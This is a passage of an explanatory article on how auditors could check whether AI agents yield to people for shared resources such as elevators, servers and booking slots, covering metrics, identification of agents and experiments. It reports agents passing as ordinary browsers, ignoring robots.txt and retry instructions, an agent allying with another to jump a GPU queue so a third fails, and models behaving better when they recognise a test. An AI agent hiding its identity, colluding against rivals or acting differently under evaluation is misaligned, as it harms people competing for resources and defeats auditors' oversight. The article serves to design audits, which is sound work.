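Leila's booking agent records when it checked the clinic's website and why it took or left each slot. An auditor could use such records to check whether agents give way, but would first have to decide what to count.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is the yield rate, the share of contested encounters in which the agent gave way when the rule required it to. Suppose a delivery robot goes to an elevator 500 times in a month. A resident is also waiting 60 of those times, and the robot gives way 54 times, so its yield rate is 90%. Its operator could truthfully say that the robot didn't push ahead of anyone on 98.8% of its trips, but that figure includes the 440 trips when nobody else was waiting.

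The robot's own records can also make the rate look too good. If its camera misses a woman standing behind a pillar, the robot records an empty lobby and the encounter isn't counted. The auditor needs a second source, such as the elevator's log of button presses or an observer who sits in the lobby for a few mornings.

The yield rate doesn't measure how long anyone waited, so an auditor should also report typical and worst waits, separately for people and agents. The worst waits reveal starvation, because one robot can wait all morning even when the typical robot wait is 40 seconds. The auditor should also count people who gave up. A patient who closes the page after a minute has no completed wait to record, so the recorded waits can be short on a site that drives people away.

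Agents can yield every time and still slow people down. In the earlier example, a server gets 2 requests a second from people and 7 from agents. Without agents, people would wait 0.025 seconds on average. With agents and strict priority without preemption, they wait 0.11 seconds, more than four times as long, because some of their requests arrive while the server is handling an agent's. The auditor should report this extra delay too, even though the agents have broken no rule.

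The auditor has to estimate how long people would wait without agents, because nobody can observe the same morning both with and without them. One way is to pause all agents during randomly chosen hours and compare people's waits in those hours with their waits in the rest. Another is to replay people's requests in a simulation that leaves the agents out.

### Why an equality index is not enough

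Network engineers often measure how evenly users share capacity with Jain's fairness index, named after the computer scientist Raj Jain. If n users receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n(x₁² + … + xₙ²))

Jain's fairness index equals 1 if everyone gets the same amount and 1/n if one of n users gets everything. Suppose two people get 4 requests a second each and two agents get 1 each. The index is 10² / (4 × 34), or about 0.74. If the agents get 4 each and the people get 1 each, it is still 0.74, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from agents. The index therefore can't show whether a server puts people first or last. Giving everyone 2.5 would score 1, even if the people wanted 4 each and were entitled to it under the server's rule.

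The index is more useful within a group. It can show whether some people get much worse service than others, or whether one company among the agents' principals takes most of the capacity that people leave.

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose an auditor observes 300 contested encounters and no violations. If the encounters are independent and the agent's true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 1%. A higher rate would make this result even less likely, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. When an auditor sees no violations, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of encounters.

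| Encounters observed | Violations | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

A robot with 60 contested encounters a month needs five months to reach 300. If its operator updates the software in the third month, the auditor may have to start again. Ten robots running the same software would need only two weeks.

The encounters also have to be varied. Three hundred meetings with the same patient neighbour give little evidence of how an agent will behave in a crowded lobby. Even a 1% violation rate can affect many people. On a website with 50,000 contested requests a day, it would mean 500 daily violations.

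### Telling agents from people

All of these measures require the auditor to know which party was the agent, which is easy at an elevator but hard on a website. If an agent passes as a person and pushes ahead of somebody, the log shows one person going ahead of another, and the auditor finds no violation. The audit therefore misses agents that pass as people, which are the ones most likely to break the rule.

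A website could make every visitor prove that they are human, but this would burden the people the rule is meant to help. It can instead guess, with errors in both directions. Suppose the server in the example mistakes 1% of people's requests for agents' and 10% of agents' requests for people's. The people it recognises wait 0.12 seconds instead of 0.11, which nobody would notice. A person it mistakes for an agent waits 1.2 seconds, about ten times as long. A site like this should therefore treat visitors as people when it is unsure, unless so many agents get through that they use up the server's capacity.

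If a concert ticket seller mistakes an agent for a person, the agent can permanently take a seat. A fan may lose the chance to buy a ticket if the seller mistakes them for an agent. Blocking all agents also harms the people they work for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that websites risk locking out well-behaved agents as they block bots more aggressively.

Agents could instead identify themselves, so that people don't have to prove anything. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a draft internet standard for this, known as Web Bot Auth. It works as follows:

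1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website gets the public key from that address and uses it to check the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the request. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it is allowed to do what it asks. But the website can count and limit all requests signed under one address, and recognise the same agent next time. An operator with a bad record can abandon its address and set up another. Someone who copies a signed request may also be able to reuse it until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

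Signing is voluntary, so an unsigned request may come from a person or from an agent that chose not to sign. Where people get priority, an agent that signs also has to wait behind them. A website could make signing worthwhile by guaranteeing a minimum share to signed agents and none to other automated traffic, much as Wikimedia gives higher limits to programs that log in.

Web Bot Auth doesn't identify the person an agent works for, so it can't show that 50 agents work for the same person. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents also send a token that is linked to their user's existing account but doesn't reveal who the user is. Agents would also state the purpose of their visit, which could help a website recognise an urgent errand, although an agent can state a false purpose.

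Proofs of personhood, such as World's eye scans, help count principals. But people can lend a proof to an agent, so it doesn't show that anyone is waiting at the screen. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out a similar problem with ordinary logins, which show that a visitor controls an account but not whether a person or a program is using it. These methods are therefore better suited to enforcing a rule of one share per person than a rule that puts people ahead of agents.

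Websites can also identify agents by how they behave. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, had seven browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum on a test website. A program that analysed typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students almost perfectly, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one of the seven agents. Several agents pasted text instead of typing it, and when Anthropic's agent was told to type, it left less than a thousandth of a second between keys.

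Such a detector might make more mistakes outside the laboratory. People who dictate text or use a password manager also fill in a field all at once, so a detector trained on students' typing could mistake some disabled people for agents. Developers could also make their agents type more slowly and unevenly. A website using this method has to record how every visitor types and moves the mouse.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by having its own volunteers and known agents use the website at the same time, and examining only the encounters between them. Three hundred such encounters would be enough to support a claim about a 1% violation rate, and no ordinary visitor would have to prove anything. But the auditor can test only agents it can get hold of, which excludes a scalper's private bot.

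### Which agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven had a published, stable name and list of internet addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

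Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so some may identify themselves even though their developers haven't documented it. More may have started signing since then. But at the time, an audit that relied on signatures would have covered only one of the 30 agents.

Some developers don't think their agents need to follow rules written for bots. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browsing agent called Comet, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch pages for a user. This is a fair point about a single visit, since an agent and a human assistant both get their claim to the page from the person they act for. It is a weaker reason for an agent not to identify itself, because agents are far easier to copy than human assistants. Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

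### Whether bots follow a website's instructions

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that tells bots which pages they may read and sometimes how long to wait between pages. Compliance is voluntary. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether bots complied on a busy website at their university. They used a version of the file with almost no restrictions for two weeks, then three stricter versions for two weeks each. The strictest told most bots to read nothing except robots.txt itself. The table gives the share of bots' behaviour that complied with each instruction.

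| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Read only one section | Read no pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Browsers that run without a screen | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average of all nine types | 62% | 31% | 26% |

The instruction to wait is the closest to a duty to yield, since it leaves the server free for others between pages. But the 62% doesn't show that the instruction changed much. Many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before being asked to, and a bot that made only one request counted as fully compliant. Of the 34 bots, 9 never opened robots.txt during this part of the test, but some of those 9 complied anyway. Auditors of a duty to yield will have the same problem, because an agent that is slow for other reasons can appear to be yielding.

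The figures for AI assistants come from a single bot, which OpenAI uses to fetch pages for ChatGPT users. At the time, OpenAI promised that this bot would respect robots.txt. By late 2026 its position was that the rules "may not apply", because a person starts each visit. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) found that the bot no longer opened robots.txt, whereas Anthropic's equivalent almost always did so before fetching a page. The test websites allowed bots to read everything, so no bot had a ban to disobey. Still, the change shows that an audit of a bot can be out of date within two years.

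Chen and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to measuring whether AI services yield on real websites. Between September and November 2026, they asked AI search services questions about pages on two websites they controlled. In some tests the website replied with an error message and a standard Retry-After instruction to wait ten seconds before trying again.

None of the services waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI's service retried too soon after a message that the site was temporarily unavailable, and gave up after a message that it had sent too many requests. Anthropic's service gave up in both cases. The service from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sent several overlapping requests, as it did throughout the study. It typically sent six per question, whereas the other two sent one.

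A service that leaves after one refusal also frees the server, so it has given way, but its own user loses out. Waiting ten seconds would have been better for that user and no worse for anyone else. The results suggest that a crowded website can't yet get these services to wait briefly and try again. However, no people were competing for the test websites, so the study measured how the services responded to an instruction, not how they treated a rival.

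OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reused a page fetched for one user to answer another user's question. This reduces contention because the website receives fewer requests, but an auditor who counted only refusals and retries would miss it. The saved copy can be out of date, sometimes by a day or more, which may be acceptable for an encyclopedia article but not for a clinic's list of open appointments.

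### How agents behave when there isn't enough

Several experiments in 2026 made AI agents compete for a scarce resource. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for one GPU, a chip used for AI computing. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of GPU time cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent had $180 and earned $500 for finishing its first stage. An agent that had just finished a stage could move one rival to the front of the queue and go to the back itself. The move was free in one version of the experiment and cost $80 in the other.

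In four of six trials, A used this option after its first stage. It always chose C, never B, which was next in line anyway. One of A's stated reasons was "Creating an ally". C often chose A in return. When the option was free, A and C tended to use all 20 cheap hours between them, and B didn't finish its job.

The alliance was unfair to B, but it finished two jobs, and the original order would have finished none. Under that order, all three agents would have completed their first stage, using 18 of the cheap hours. The two hours left were too few for anyone's second stage, and no agent could afford the $600 that stage cost at the higher price. Jain's index for GPU hours would be 1 for the original order and 0.67 for the alliance, so an auditor who looked only at equality would prefer the original order even though every job would have failed.

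The $80 fee made the alliance temporary. A finished both stages and C finished one, which left four hours at the lower price, too few for B's first stage. B couldn't afford the higher price, so charging for priority doesn't seem to have helped B.

In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could request between 2 and 8. If their requests totaled more than 20, every agent's share shrank sharply. For example, five agents requesting 8 units would get 2 each, while five requesting 4 would get all 4. Agents told to put avoiding overload ahead of their own task caused less overload than agents told the opposite, but still caused some. This supports enforcing such limits in the software around the model.

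*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* used seven agents with language models far smaller than those in commercial agents. When only one agent could use the resource at a time and agents could form tribes, demand was too high in 91.5% of rounds, and the most successful type of agent won 84.2% of the time. Whenever demand was too high, the scoring rewarded agents that had held back, so the successful agents must have won by holding back, rather than by seizing the resource, in at least three-quarters of all rounds. The language models forecast demand, and ordinary code turned each forecast into a weighted coin toss that decided what the agent did.

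Agents can also leave capacity unused by all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one last chance each to send a job to one of two servers. One server could handle six jobs and the other two, so eight could succeed. The agents all learned that the larger server, which had been down, was working again, but they couldn't see one another's choices. With four of the five models tested, almost every agent chose the larger server, so about six jobs succeeded and the smaller server went almost unused. With the fifth, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, too many agents chose the smaller server, and an average of 4.88 jobs succeeded.

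Giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average to 7.42 with Gemini and from 6.00 to 7.38 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. It made little difference with two of the other models.

A rule for giving way could also waste capacity. If 40 agents pause for exactly a minute when a website gets busy, the site may stand idle for part of that minute and then receive 40 requests at once. Agents should therefore pause for random lengths of time, and auditors should record how often capacity goes unused while agents wait.

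None of these experiments included human rivals. They suggest that agents may form alliances, ask for too much or crowd into one place, but they don't show whether an agent would push ahead of a person. Agents might treat people more considerately than they treat other agents, or less considerately if, for example, they receive messages from other agents but no sign that a person is waiting.

A better test would give agents the same booking task many times and change only whether the rival for the last slot was a person, another agent or an unidentified party. With 500 runs of each version, researchers could usually detect a difference of ten percentage points in how often the agents gave way. They would also need to run some tests with real people to measure how long the agents delayed them.

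Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and a story about three agents sharing one GPU looks very much like a test. OpenAI instructs its models to treat side effects as real even in apparent tests, but this may not prevent the problem. An auditor should therefore compare test results with records of ordinary use. If an agent yields in all 300 tests but in only 270 of 300 real encounters, the tests overstate how often it yields in practice. The model may have recognised the tests, or the real encounters may have been harder, perhaps because the agent didn't notice some of the people.

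### Who could carry out an audit

The owner of the resource, the agent's developer or operator, and a regulator could each check whether agents give way, but they would need different records.

| Auditor | Records needed | What these records can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the resource | When each request arrived, started and finished, whether it seemed to come from a person or an agent, and how busy the resource was | Why the agent acted as it did, and whether its errand was urgent |
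| Developer or operator | What the agent detected, when and why it waited or went ahead, any exemption it claimed, and the software version | People the agent failed to detect |
| Regulator | Samples of both sets of records for the same encounters, and complaints from the public | Encounters that nobody recorded or reported |

The developer has the most detailed information about the agent but also the strongest interest in a good result. The owner may have a conflict of interest too, for example if a website sells faster access to companies that run agents. A regulator could compare the two sets of records and investigate where they differ. If agents signed their requests, the regulator could match the records by signature. At an elevator, it would have to match them by time, so the clocks would need to be synchronized. If the robot's clock is five seconds slow, the robot can seem to have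 arrived before a resident who was there first.

Many agents may not keep records good enough to check whether they give way. Staufer and colleagues found that only 10 of the 30 agents in their index provided detailed records of their actions and reasoning. Twelve offered users no way to monitor usage, or told them only when they had reached a limit. Some developers may keep fuller records internally, but an outside auditor would need the right to see them.

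The building also has to protect the privacy of the people in the records. A log of when each resident uses the elevator would reveal who works nights and who has visitors. The auditor needs to know only that a person arrived at 8:31, not which person. The building can delete the records once the time for complaints has passed.

Detailed records can also show what to fix. Suppose a resident complains that a robot boarded an elevator ahead of her. The elevator's log shows that she pressed the button at 8:31:05, and the robot's log shows that it boarded at 8:31:20 without detecting anyone. The rule for giving way may be fine, but the operator needs to improve how the robot detects people.
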